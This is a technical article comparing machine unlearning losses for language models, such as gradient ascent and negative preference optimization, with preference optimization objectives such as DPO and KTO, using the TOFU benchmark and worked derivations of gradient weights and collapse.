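# Unlearning Losses and Preference Optimization Objectives for Language Models: Their Shared Form and What It Implies

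## What unlearning and preference optimization each try to do

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of some training data from a model after training has finished. People want it because language models memorize personal details, copyrighted text and dangerous technical knowledge, and because privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give individuals a right to have their data deleted. Preference optimization trains a model on comparisons. Someone marks one answer as better than another, and training shifts the model toward the better one. It is used for alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. Although the two methods have different purposes, their losses (the quantities that training minimizes) are closely related, and several unlearning losses are preference losses with one part removed.

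The two fields start from different places, as an example from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark about invented writers, shows. One of its questions is what genre of books Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in, and the answer in the training data is historical fiction. Suppose a model has learned this, and someone requests that it forget Montenegro.

Unlearning puts the question and its answer in the *forget set*, the prompts and answers whose influence should be removed. It doesn't specify what the model should answer instead. The result is judged against a model that never read about Montenegro, which would presumably make a fluent guess, such as romance, crime, or occasionally historical fiction, since many novelists write it. Preference optimization also needs a second answer to the same question and a judgment of which is better, for example that "I don't know"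 is better than "historical fiction". Training then makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other, without reference to a model that never read about Montenegro.

### Unlearning and the retrained model

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition of unlearning. It splits a model's training data into the forget set and the *retain set*, which is everything else. The *retrained model* is one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the edited model behaves like the retrained one. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) separates exact unlearning, where the two models' parameters are indistinguishable, from approximate unlearning, where a rough match in parameters or behavior is enough. Methods that fine-tune an already trained language model with a special loss are approximate.

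Exact unlearning is easy to describe but expensive to carry out. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced SISA, a scheme that limits how far any one data point can influence training, so that a deletion requires less retraining. It was 4.63 times faster than retraining from scratch on a dataset of shopping records, and 1.36 times faster on ImageNet, a much harder image task. But a developer has to train the model this way from the start, so SISA can't be used on models that already exist, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They add that for a large language model, the retrained model is generally unavailable even for comparison, because retraining costs too much and outside auditors can't get the data. They therefore adopt a looser goal, that the model should no longer memorize what is in the forget set and should keep everything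 else. That goal is usable, but it doesn't specify what the model should answer about Montenegro, which the retrained model would have settled.

The simplest approximate method is *gradient ascent* (GA). Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, applied it to language models early on, by flipping the sign of the ordinary training objective. Ordinary training minimizes the prediction loss, −log π_θ(y|x), where x is the prompt, y the answer, and π_θ(y|x) the probability that a model with weights θ gives to y. For an answer of many tokens the log-probability is the sum over its tokens. GA minimizes the negative of that loss on the forget set:

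L_GA(θ) = E_forget[ log π_θ(y|x) ]

E_forget is the average over the forget set. As the loss falls, the forget-set answers become less likely. The loss has no lower bound. The log of a probability of one in a thousand is about −6.9, and the log of one in a billion is about −20.7, so making an already unlikely answer even less likely still lowers the loss.

Jang and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than it reproduced unseen text on average, and they reported little or no damage to general ability in the larger models. Those models are all small by present standards. But when Zhang and colleagues later ran GA alone on the TOFU task, the model's usefulness quickly dropped to zero.

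Why would anyone expect GA to approximate the retrained model? The rationale, as Zhang and colleagues put it, is that the original model got where it is by descending the loss on both sets, so climbing back up the loss on the forget set should roughly "revert" that part of training. This is a reasonable first intuition, and it is off in a way that simple bookkeeping exposes. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, write the original training objective as R(θ) + F(θ), the loss on the retain set (with a regularization term) plus the loss on the forget set. Retraining minimizes R(θ) alone. The common compromise between ascent and retention minimizes

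R(θ) − ρ·F(θ), with ρ > 0.

So the forget loss has weight 1 in the original training, weight 0 in retraining and weight −ρ in ascent, which means ascent tries to raise the forget loss rather than just leaving it out. The retrained model would still guess historical fiction for Montenegro about as often as it would for any unknown novelist, but ascent can push that rate lower. Zhao and colleagues solve for the difference exactly in linear regression. Except in special cases, the gap between the two models' outputs vanishes only as ρ goes to zero, and past a certain ρ the ascent objective has no minimum. Pure GA is even further from retraining because it drops R(θ).

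That is the reason for the *retain loss*, an added term that preserves the model's behavior on the retain set. The basic version is the prediction loss on retain-set examples, −E_retain[ log π_θ(y|x) ]. Another version penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's predictions and the current model's on those examples. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Maini and colleagues found that methods with access to retain data did better than methods that used only the forget set.

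### Preference optimization and the derivation of DPO

Preference data come in pairs. For a prompt x, a person compares two answers and picks a preferred one, y_w, over a rejected one, y_l (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). To turn such choices into something trainable, one needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, R(x,y), and that

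P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( R(x,y_w) − R(x,y_l) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If two answers have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 2, its chance is about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them. Much of what follows relies on this fact.

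Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older recipe, has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons. Then they train the language model to earn a high reward while staying close to a *reference model* π_ref, the frozen copy of the model as it stood before this training:

maximize E_{y∼π}[ R(x,y) ] − β·KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and because without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A larger β penalizes moving away from the reference model more strongly.

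In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that one can skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their argument has four steps.

First, find the best possible policy ("policy" being the reinforcement-learning word for the model as a distribution over answers). With a little algebra the objective above becomes −β·KL(π ‖ π*) + β·log Z(x), where

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( R(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

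and Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(R(x,y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions coincide. So the best policy is π* itself: the reference model, reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

A smaller β lets the reward move the optimal policy further from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives 90% to "historical fiction" and 10% to "romance", and the reward for historical fiction is one point lower. The optimal policy then gives historical fiction about 55% when β = 0.5 and about 0.04% when β = 0.1.

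Second, turn the formula around and solve for the reward:

R(x,y) = β·log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x)

Any reward function can thus be written in terms of its optimal policy. But the expression includes Z(x), a sum over every answer the model could write, which would take far too much computation to evaluate.

Third, we substitute this reward into the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β·log Z(x), and the term cancels. With only one answer, it would remain.

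Fourth, replace the unknown π* with the model in training, π_θ, and choose its weights so that the observed human choices become as probable as possible. It helps to have a name for the quantity that keeps turning up, the *log-ratio* of an answer:

r(y) = log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

It starts at zero, because the model in training starts as a copy of the reference model. A log-ratio of −2.3 means that the answer has become ten times less likely than it was. The *direct preference optimization* (DPO) loss is then

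L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β·r(y_w) − β·r(y_l) ) ]

This loss is ordinary logistic regression on the gap between two log-ratios. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the KL penalty is now implicit in the use of the reference model. Zhang and colleagues write the same loss with a factor of 1/β in front, which changes its scale but not the location of its minimum.

The gradient shows what β does during training. For each pair, the update raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with a strength proportional to σ(β·r(y_l) − β·r(y_w)). At the start both log-ratios are zero and this factor is one half. Once the preferred answer's log-ratio is 10 higher than the other's, the factor is still 0.27 with β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, but with β = 1 it is about 0.00005 and the pair has almost no effect on training. Because β multiplies the log-ratio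 here, people call it an inverse temperature, even though in the formula for π* it divides the reward as a temperature would. The two roles agree in practice, because a small β lets the model move further before the updates weaken. Rafailov and colleagues considered this weakening essential. When they removed the weighting, so that the updates had constant strength as they do in GA, the language model could degenerate.

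### The TOFU benchmark

To compare unlearning methods, researchers need a case where the retrained model is available, so Maini and colleagues built TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. In a first trial with 50 authors, they left the details to GPT-4, which gave most of the authors birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with words such as "echoes" and "whispers". These patterns could let knowledge from pretraining leak into the task, so for the final set Maini and colleagues fixed the birthplace, birth year, genre, parents' professions and other attributes beforehand.

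They then fine-tuned existing models on the 4,000 pairs. For Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the overlap between its answers and the true ones rose from 0.36 to 0.98 on a scale of 0 to 1. All of the model's information about these people comes from that fine-tuning, so the retrained model can be made with little compute by fine-tuning the same base model again without some of the authors. The three standard tasks are to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people).

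*Forget quality* measures how close the unlearned model comes to the retrained one on the forget set. It is computed from a *truth ratio* for each question, which is the average probability the model gives to five wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a correct one, all adjusted for length. A model that knows the fact has a low ratio. The correct answer is a paraphrase, since fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the original wording. For Montenegro, the paraphrase is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and one wrong answer replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance".

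Maini and colleagues collect these ratios over the forget set for both models and compare the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative curves. Forget quality is the p-value. A value above 0.05, the usual threshold, means the test found no significant difference between the unlearned model and the retrained one. The test can detect a failure to forget. When a Llama-2-7B trained on all the authors was compared with one trained without the 10% to be forgotten, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. The test also catches overshooting, because a model that gives the true answer an extremely low probability differs from the retrained model, as does one that still retains the answer. However, a high p-value is only a failure to find a difference, which is weaker than evidence that the models are the same, and the 1% task provides only 40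 questions, so the test has much less data than it would with 400.

*Model utility* measures performance on everything else. It combines the probability of the right answer, the overlap with the true wording and a version of the truth ratio, each measured on the retained authors, real authors and general facts about the world. Utility is the harmonic mean of these nine scores, which all lie between 0 and 1, and a single low score lowers it sharply. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08. This strictness is deliberate because unlearning can damage a model's language as well as its memory. When asked about the career plans of another invented author, one of the unlearned Llama models produced a sentence that ended in "running running running".

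None of the four baseline methods that Maini and colleagues tested exceeded a forget quality of 0.05 on the 1% task, even after ten epochs, and on the larger tasks the models that reached a high forget quality had become unusable. Zhang and colleagues, who measured after every gradient step, found that some baselines did exceed 0.05 on the 1% task. GA's forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply, so the two results may differ partly because of when each group measured. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% task, the easiest one, within the year. TOFU is still in use, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the field's "de facto testbed".

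### Is unlearning a kind of alignment training?

Researchers have linked unlearning and alignment before. Maini and colleagues remark that alignment can be framed as unlearning at the level of behavior, but they leave it out of TOFU because it is a field of its own. Qiu and colleagues describe unlearning as a technique for "negative alignment", the half of alignment that stops a model from producing what it shouldn't. Both are debatable ways of sorting research topics.

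Zhang and colleagues treated each forget-set answer as the rejected response in a preference pair that has no preferred response. They removed the preferred-response term from the DPO loss and called the result *negative preference optimization* (NPO). Others use "I don't know" as the preferred response. Both approaches produce a loss with the form of a preference loss, including the log-ratio and β.

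The aims still differ. In preference optimization, the reference model is a decent model that training should stay close to. In unlearning, the reference model still contains the information to be forgotten, such as what Carmen Montenegro writes, and the loss doesn't include the target, a model retrained without that information. The desired results also differ. An aligned model may decline to give an answer that it could still produce, which is *suppression*. Someone who asks for their data to be deleted wants *removal*, so that the model no longer holds the information. The shared form of the losses raises the question of whether unlearning is a kind of alignment training, and whether it therefore suppresses information instead of removing it.

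## Negative preference optimization as DPO without a preferred answer

Zhang and colleagues introduced negative preference optimization (NPO), which is the DPO loss with the preferred answer removed. Its gradient is the GA gradient multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the answer becomes less likely.

### From DPO to NPO

The derivation starts from the DPO loss in the scaled form that Zhang and colleagues use:

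L_DPO(θ) = −(1/β)·E[ log σ( β·r(y_w) − β·r(y_l) ) ]

In the Montenegro example, y_l is "historical fiction" and y_w would be whichever answer someone liked better. Nobody has supplied one, so delete the term with y_w, write y for the remaining answer, and average over the forget set:

−(1/β)·E_forget[ log σ( −β·r(y) ) ]

Because σ(−t) = 1/(1 + e^t), the expression −log σ(−t) equals log(1 + e^t). Substituting this, and doubling the result so that the gradient has a convenient size at the start of training, gives the NPO loss:

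L_NPO(θ) = (2/β)·E_forget[ log( 1 + exp(β·r(y)) ) ]

At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero and the loss is (2/β)·log 2, or about 13.9 with β = 0.1. The loss falls as the forget-set answers become less likely than they were under the reference model.

Deleting the preferred answer's term has the same effect as keeping it and fixing r(y_w) at zero. NPO is therefore DPO with an imaginary preferred answer whose probability never changes. Ordinary DPO can lower its loss by making the preferred answer more likely or the rejected answer less likely, but NPO can do so only by making the forget-set answer less likely.

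What does fixing that log-ratio assume? Zhang and colleagues simply ignore the term, but one can work out the assumption from the derivation of DPO. There, each answer's reward was β·r(y) + β·log Z(x), and the second part cancelled only because there were two answers. Suppose the imaginary answer has reward R₀. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its chance of winning against y is

σ( R₀ − β·r(y) − β·log Z(x) )

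This matches NPO's σ(−β·r(y)) only if R₀ = β·log Z(x). Z(x) is the average of exp(R(x,y)/β) over answers sampled from the reference model, so β·log Z(x) is a kind of average of their rewards that gives more weight to higher ones. NPO thus assumes that the forget-set answer loses to one roughly as good as the reference model's own answers. That is an odd standard for unlearning, because the reference model's most common answer may be the one to forget.

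Real answers can't all stay at a log-ratio of zero either, since probabilities add up to one. If the reference model gives "historical fiction" 90% and training brings this close to zero, the other answers together go from 10% to nearly 100%, a log-ratio of about 2.3. With β = 0.1, this changes the number inside σ by only 0.23, so the error is small here. If the reference model had memorized the answer and gave it 99.9%, the change would be 0.69.

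Comparisons between answers determine only differences in reward, so a loss on a single answer must get its zero point from another source. NPO uses the reference model, while KTO, an alignment method for answers that people rate one at a time, uses a different source.

### The gradient weight and the limit of small β

The derivative of log(1 + exp(β·r)) with respect to r is β·σ(β·r). The factor 2/β cancels the β and leaves 2σ(β·r). Since the reference model is frozen, r changes only through log π_θ, and the gradients of the two losses are

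∇L_GA = E_forget[ ∇ log π_θ(y|x) ]

∇L_NPO = E_forget[ W·∇ log π_θ(y|x) ], where W = 2σ( β·r(y) )

At the start of training r is zero, so σ(0) is one half, W is 1, and NPO's first gradient is exactly GA's. Without the factor 2/β, that gradient would be β/2 times as large, or 5% of GA's with β = 0.1. The factor matters mainly when developers add a retain loss, because it then affects the balance between forgetting and retaining. It would matter little for NPO alone, because Zhang and colleagues note that AdamW, the optimizer they used, is in practice insensitive to the scale of the loss.

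As the answer becomes less likely, W falls towards zero. If a later update made the answer more likely than it was at the start, W would rise above 1, towards a maximum of 2, and NPO's gradient would be larger than GA's.

A smaller β makes W fall more slowly. In the limit β → 0, σ(β·r) is one half whatever the log-ratio, W is always 1, and NPO becomes GA. Zhang and colleagues prove this as their Proposition 1, for the loss as well as for the gradient. When β is small, exp(β·r) is approximately 1 + β·r, so

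(2/β)·log( (1 + exp(β·r))/2 ) ≈ (2/β)·log( 1 + β·r/2 ) ≈ r

The left side is the NPO loss for one answer minus (2/β)·log 2. The right side, averaged over the forget set, is the GA loss minus the average of log π_ref. Both subtracted quantities are fixed during training, so in the limit the two losses differ only by a constant.

Extending the same approximation one term beyond the proof gives r + β·r²/4, so NPO acts like GA with a weak penalty on the squared log-ratio while the log-ratios are small compared with 1/β. But the limit holds for a fixed model, and for any β above zero, a long enough training run moves the log-ratios out of this range. W falls to one half once the answer's log-probability has dropped by 1.1/β nats, which is 11 nats with β = 0.1 and 110 nats with β = 0.01. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, and losing one makes an answer about 2.7 times less likely.)

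Zhang and colleagues also point out that removing the 1 inside the logarithm recovers GA. The loss becomes (2/β)·log exp(β·r) = 2r, which is GA apart from a constant and a factor of two. If we read NPO as a version of DPO, the 1 is exp(β·0), the contribution of the imaginary answer with a log-ratio of zero, so removing it leaves nothing to compare the forget-set answer with.

### Catastrophic collapse and the lower bound

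GA quickly ruins a model, which Zhang and colleagues call *catastrophic collapse*. Utility and forget quality both drop, and the model's answers turn into gibberish. Developers can try to stop training before the collapse, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop.

They blame the way GA treats an answer the model has already stopped giving. A language model computes a score, or logit, for each possible token and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. If the probability is 90%, GA pushes the logit down with a strength of 0.1. If the probability is almost zero, the strength is almost 1. GA therefore pushes hardest on tokens that are already unlikely, and it keeps doing so until training stops.

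Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give a related explanation in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*. They write GA's gradient as (1/p)·∇p, where p is the probability of a token, and report that 1/p exceeded 10¹⁷ around the 30th step of a training run. That number overstates how much the gradient grows, because ∇p with respect to the logits contains a factor of p that cancels the 1/p. The gradient with respect to the token's logit levels off near 1, and the damage occurs because it does not shrink toward zero.

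NPO's push fades because its loss flattens out. Each term of the NPO loss is the logarithm of one plus a positive number, so the loss can't fall below zero, while GA's loss can fall without limit. The NPO loss never reaches zero, because softmax never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so no finite set of weights minimizes the NPO loss on its own. W becomes tiny but stays positive, and a model trained only on NPO would keep moving away from the forget-set answer indefinitely, more and more slowly.

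The table below follows a single answer with β = 0.1, the value used in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a recent benchmark that includes NPO among its methods. The last two columns come from a simplified calculation in which every GA step lowers the answer's log-probability by exactly one nat and every NPO step lowers it by W nats. NPO then needs about ½·[ u + (exp(β·u) − 1)/β ] steps to lower it by u nats.

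| Nats lost | GA's weight | NPO's weight W | NPO loss | GA steps | NPO steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 13.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.24 | 2.5 | 20 | 42 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 60 | 2,042 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.00009 | 0.0009 | 100 | about 110,000 |

An answer that has lost 20 nats is about 500 million times less likely than before, but if it is 20 tokens long, each token is on average only 2.7 times less likely. At that point NPO still pushes at about a quarter of GA's strength, and at 60 nats it has almost stopped. This strength depends heavily on β. Wang and colleagues used β = 0.5 for NPO in their benchmark runs on TOFU, which reduces W to 0.00009 at 20 nats.

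### The divergence theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove the difference in speed (their Theorem 2) for logistic regression, a much simpler model than a language model. Each input x is a list of d numbers, the answer y is 0 or 1, and the model gives y = 1 the probability σ(⟨x,θ⟩), where ⟨x,θ⟩ is the inner product of the input with the weights. The forget set has n examples, with n no larger than d. The inputs have bounded length and are nearly orthogonal, meaning the inner product of any two is at most a constant divided by n, so changing the model's score on one barely changes its score on the others. Training is plain gradient descent with step size η (at most 1 for NPO) and no retain loss.

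The theorem concerns the distance from the initial model, which Zhang and colleagues measure by the changes in score on the forget inputs (the square root of the sum of their squares). After t steps this distance is

for GA, between C₁·η·t/√n and C₂·η·t/√n

for NPO, between C₃·√n·log(1 + C₄·η·t/n) and C₃·√n·log(1 + C₅·η·t/n)

The C's are positive constants that depend on the bounds on the inputs and the initial weights, and for NPO also on β. GA moves away linearly in the number of steps, while NPO moves away logarithmically, which Zhang and colleagues describe as exponentially slower.

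The reason lies in the proof, where near-orthogonality makes it possible to follow each forget example almost separately. Under GA, an example's score moves by a roughly constant amount per step. Under NPO, it moves by an amount roughly proportional to exp(−β·b), where b is how far the score has already moved, so after t steps b has grown roughly as (1/β)·log(1 + constant·t).

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, prove a similar result for a softmax over any number of options. They study reinforcement learning that reuses old failures as negative examples. If the push on a failure keeps its full strength, the log-odds of repeating it eventually fall linearly and its probability falls exponentially. If the push is instead weighted in proportion to the probability raised to a power β, the log-odds fall like (1/β)·log t and the probability like t^(−1/β). NPO's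 weight W differs from theirs, but once an answer is far below its initial probability, W is close to 2·(π_θ/π_ref)^β. This is also proportional to π_θ^β, so the same rate should apply. That rate is slow only compared with GA's. With β = 0.1 the probability falls like t^(−10), so ten times as many steps still make the answer ten billion times less likely.

The theorem is limited evidence about language models. It includes no retained data, and its distance counts only changes on the forget inputs, whereas catastrophic collapse is mostly damage to everything else. In the theorem's model, an input orthogonal to all the forget inputs would keep its score under either loss, however long training went on. Language model inputs overlap too much for this. Twenty questions about the same author share most of their words, and the text to forget shares its grammar and vocabulary with the text to keep.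 A language model's internal features also change during training, while those of a logistic regression are fixed.

The optimizer differs too. AdamW divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so when W shrinks on all examples at once, the steps shrink by less than W does. The step counts in the table therefore can't be used to predict how many steps a real training run would take.

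Zhang and colleagues' experiments cover some of what the theorem leaves out. In one, they trained a small network on 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples, all generated with 16 input dimensions, and compared each unlearned model with a retrained one. On the forget examples, GA and NPO both came close to the retrained model within 1,200 steps. On the retain examples, GA kept moving away from the retrained model even with a retain loss, while NPO with a retain loss drifted slowly and then leveled off. As β shrank, NPO's path approached GA's, in line with Proposition 1.

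They saw a similar contrast in Llama-2-7B on the 10% TOFU task. The KL divergence from the original model on the forget set exploded under GA. Under NPO it grew much more slowly and settled at a moderate level. The falling learning rate in these runs may partly explain why it settled, since logarithmic growth alone would not level off.

### Whether NPO is preference learning

A forget set is a list of answers to remove, compiled without comparing pairs of answers. NPO treats each answer on the list as if it had lost a comparison. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025), a later unlearning paper, similarly describes NPO as lacking an explicit positive preference signal. Why, then, describe NPO in terms of preferences rather than as a reweighted GA?

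For a forget set with a single answer, NPO only rescales GA's gradient, so with small enough steps of plain gradient descent the two methods take the model along the same path at different speeds. With many answers, NPO can weight each one differently, and the combined gradient can then point in a different direction from GA's. The practical question is whether these differences help or NPO is just GA with automatic early stopping.

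Wang and colleagues investigated this with a measure they call the *gradient effect*, which is the dot product of the unlearning loss's gradient and the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss on some chosen data. A small training step on the unlearning loss changes the prediction loss by roughly minus the step size times this dot product. A good unlearning loss should therefore have a negative effect on the forget set, where the prediction loss should rise, and an effect of zero or more on the retained data. They tracked both effects over about 60 training steps on the 5% TOFU task, using Llama-2-7B.

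GA's effect on the forget set fell to about −350,000, and its effect on the retained data followed a similar course, so forgetting did about as much harm as good, or more. NPO's effects were much smaller and faded sooner. With β at 1 or 2, NPO harmed the retained data less than it affected the forget set, but it still did some harm. Wang and colleagues found no existing unlearning loss that avoided this harm entirely.

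The average W fell quickly from 1 to 0, which looks like early stopping. To find out whether the weights did anything more, Wang and colleagues split NPO's effect into contributions from individual forget examples, each equal to W times the effect GA would have had. Examples with high weights tended to be those on which GA would do little harm to the retained data, so the weights did more than slow training uniformly. However, these examples also contributed less to forgetting. A plausible explanation is that answers keep high weights when they lose probability slowly, and this happens on examples with small gradients, which have little effect on either forgetting or retention.

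The weights were also sometimes wrong. Some examples that would have helped forgetting with little harm got low weights, and with β = 1 some very harmful examples got weights between 0.4 and 0.6. These errors were more common early in training.

If the benefit comes from a weight that fades, other fading weights should also work, and Wang and colleagues tested some. Their weighted GA multiplies each token's log-probability by the token's current probability raised to a chosen power, with no reference model or comparison. They scored the results by extraction strength, which is higher when a model can reproduce the original answers with less help. It should be low for the forget set and high for retained data. On the 5% task with Llama-2-7B, with a KL retain loss added to each method, weighted GA scored 0.005 on the forget set and 0.47 on retained data, compared with 0.076 and 0.17 for NPO.

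This is the best evidence for calling NPO a reweighted GA, since a method without any preference learning gave a better trade-off. It is not conclusive, because NPO had better forget quality on that task and so was closer to the retrained model, although both methods failed the test by a wide margin.

Wang and colleagues also applied NPO's own weight to each token separately. This improved on NPO in most of their comparisons, but the individual weights were hard to interpret. For example, in an answer about a writer who had won "the illustrious Irwin Literary Prize", parts of the prize's name got small weights and the word "his" got a relatively large one.

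However, the argument from reweighting would also apply to DPO. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the gradients of NPO and DPO in the same form, with a diminishing weight on the term that pushes down the rejected answer. Nobody concludes from this that DPO isn't preference learning. DPO is preference learning because its data are comparisons, and the dispute about whether NPO is preference learning is really about its data too.

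The same researchers looked for signs that NPO guides a model towards particular answers even though its loss specifies none. They took the final model's answers to held-out prompts as the endpoint of training and computed whether an NPO step at earlier checkpoints would move the model towards those answers. It would have done so at every checkpoint they examined on the 5% TOFU task, with Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. They read this as evidence of a stable implicit target, which would make NPO a little more like training with a preferred answer. But one would expect training steps to move a model towards its final answers to some extent. They also applied the test to NPO, DPO and two reinforcement-learning methods but not to GA, so the result can't be attributed to the part of NPO that comes from DPO.

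A better reason to keep the word "preference" is that the preference model explains features of NPO that would otherwise look arbitrary. W gets its form from the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model, whereas the power in weighted GA is a free choice. W also depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen since unlearning began, so an answer that was already improbable starts with the same weight as any other. Weighted GA would give its tokens low weights from the first step.

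The Bradley–Terry model also explains why the NPO loss has no minimum. If 88% of people prefer one answer to another, the DPO loss for that pair is lowest when the two rewards differ by 2, which with β = 0.1 is a gap of 20 between the log-ratios. If everyone prefers the same answer, a wider gap always fits the data slightly better, so no gap is best. DPO has this problem with any pair that only one person has judged. NPO has it with every answer in the forget set, because each of them always loses to the imaginary answer. NPO therefore fits a real preference model to unanimous preferences that nobody expressed. For Montenegro, the preferences should be divided, with "historical fiction" still winning about as often as an uninformed guess would produce it, but a forget set has no place to record that.

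## What the unwanted answer is compared with when no preferred answer is given

NPO compares each forget-set answer with an imaginary answer whose log-ratio stays at zero, but zero is only one possible choice. A more general loss for a single unwanted answer is

(2/β)·log( 1 + exp( β·(r(y) − z) ) )

where z is the *comparison point*. NPO sets z to zero. With a higher z, the unwanted answer counts as having already fallen further, so the push on it is weaker. With a negative z, the push lasts longer. Alignment researchers have to choose a comparison point too, because much of the feedback that people give is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer.

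### KTO and the KL divergence

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took their comparison point from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. According to this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, and they become less sensitive to further changes as they move away from it. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a label on each answer, desirable or undesirable. If undesirable answers have a weight of 1, the loss on them is

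L_KTO(θ) = E_undesirable[ σ( β·(r(y) − z₀) ) ], where z₀ = KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

This KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the answers that the current model would write, so KTO compares the unwanted answer with the model's typical answer. In the Montenegro example, as the probability of "historical fiction" approaches zero, the log-ratio of the other answers and z₀ both approach 2.3. The exact KL divergence therefore provides the correction that NPO omits by fixing the log-ratio of its imaginary answer at zero.

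Sampling enough answers to compute z₀ is too slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched answers, and replace a negative average with zero. They don't let the gradient flow through z₀. With a forget set alone, the mismatched answers would also be answers to forget. Training would probably make them less likely after any prompt, so the average would be negative and z₀ would be zero, as in NPO.

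KTO's loss also has a different shape, which changes its gradient weight. The table gives this weight for both methods with z₀ = 0, each scaled to 1 at the start of training.

| β·r(y) | NPO: 2σ(β·r) | KTO: 4σ(β·r)·(1 − σ(β·r)) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +4 | 1.96 | 0.07 |

Both weights shrink as the unwanted answer becomes less likely, and KTO's eventually stays at about twice NPO's. As the answer becomes more likely, NPO's weight grows while KTO's falls almost to zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's contribution to KTO's gradient goes to zero at both extremes, provided that the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded. They consider this useful for alignment because an "undesirable" answer that is very likely under the model may be mislabeled. However, KTO can also ignore answers that are important but hard to learn from.

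Large positive values of β·r hardly matter for unlearning. No probability exceeds one, so a log-ratio can't exceed −log π_ref(y|x). If the reference model gives an answer 90%, its log-ratio can rise to 0.1 at most, while β·r = +4 with β = 0.1 would require a log-ratio of 40. A positive z₀ matters more. If the model's own answers have drifted by 20 nats, so z₀ = 20, an unwanted answer that hasn't moved has β·(r − z₀) = −2 and a weight of 0.42. KTO thus slows down when the whole model drifts, which may limit damage but can also fail to remove some unwanted answers.

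Ethayarajh and colleagues tested these choices by aligning Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing z₀ lowered the score by 3.6 points on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Replacing KTO's curve with the logarithmic one, which for undesirable answers is NPO's curve with the comparison point at z₀, lowered the scores by 9.4 and 11.0 points. A straight line, which turns the loss on undesirable answers into GA, lowered the BBH score from 52.6 to 6.1. So the collapse known from unlearning also occurs in alignment, even when the data include desirable answers.

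Those desirable answers limit what we can conclude about unlearning from the tests. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of them and still did better than DPO with Llama-7B, but they increased the weight of the rest to compensate. They recommend giving the desirable answers at least as much total weight as the undesirable ones, which is impossible when there are no desirable answers.

### Binary classifier optimization and the reward shift

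A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a label, so one could simply train a classifier to predict it. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use β·r(y) as the classifier's score. For one answer of each kind, the standard classification loss is

−log σ( β·r(y_w) ) − log σ( −β·r(y_l) )

The classification loss is always larger than the DPO loss for the same pair. If a is β·r(y_w) and b is β·r(y_l), the DPO loss is the logarithm of 1 + e^(b−a). The classification loss is the logarithm of (1 + e^(−a))·(1 + e^b), which multiplies out to 1 + e^(b−a) + e^(−a) + e^b. The two extra terms, e^(−a) and e^b, are positive, so lowering the classification loss lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

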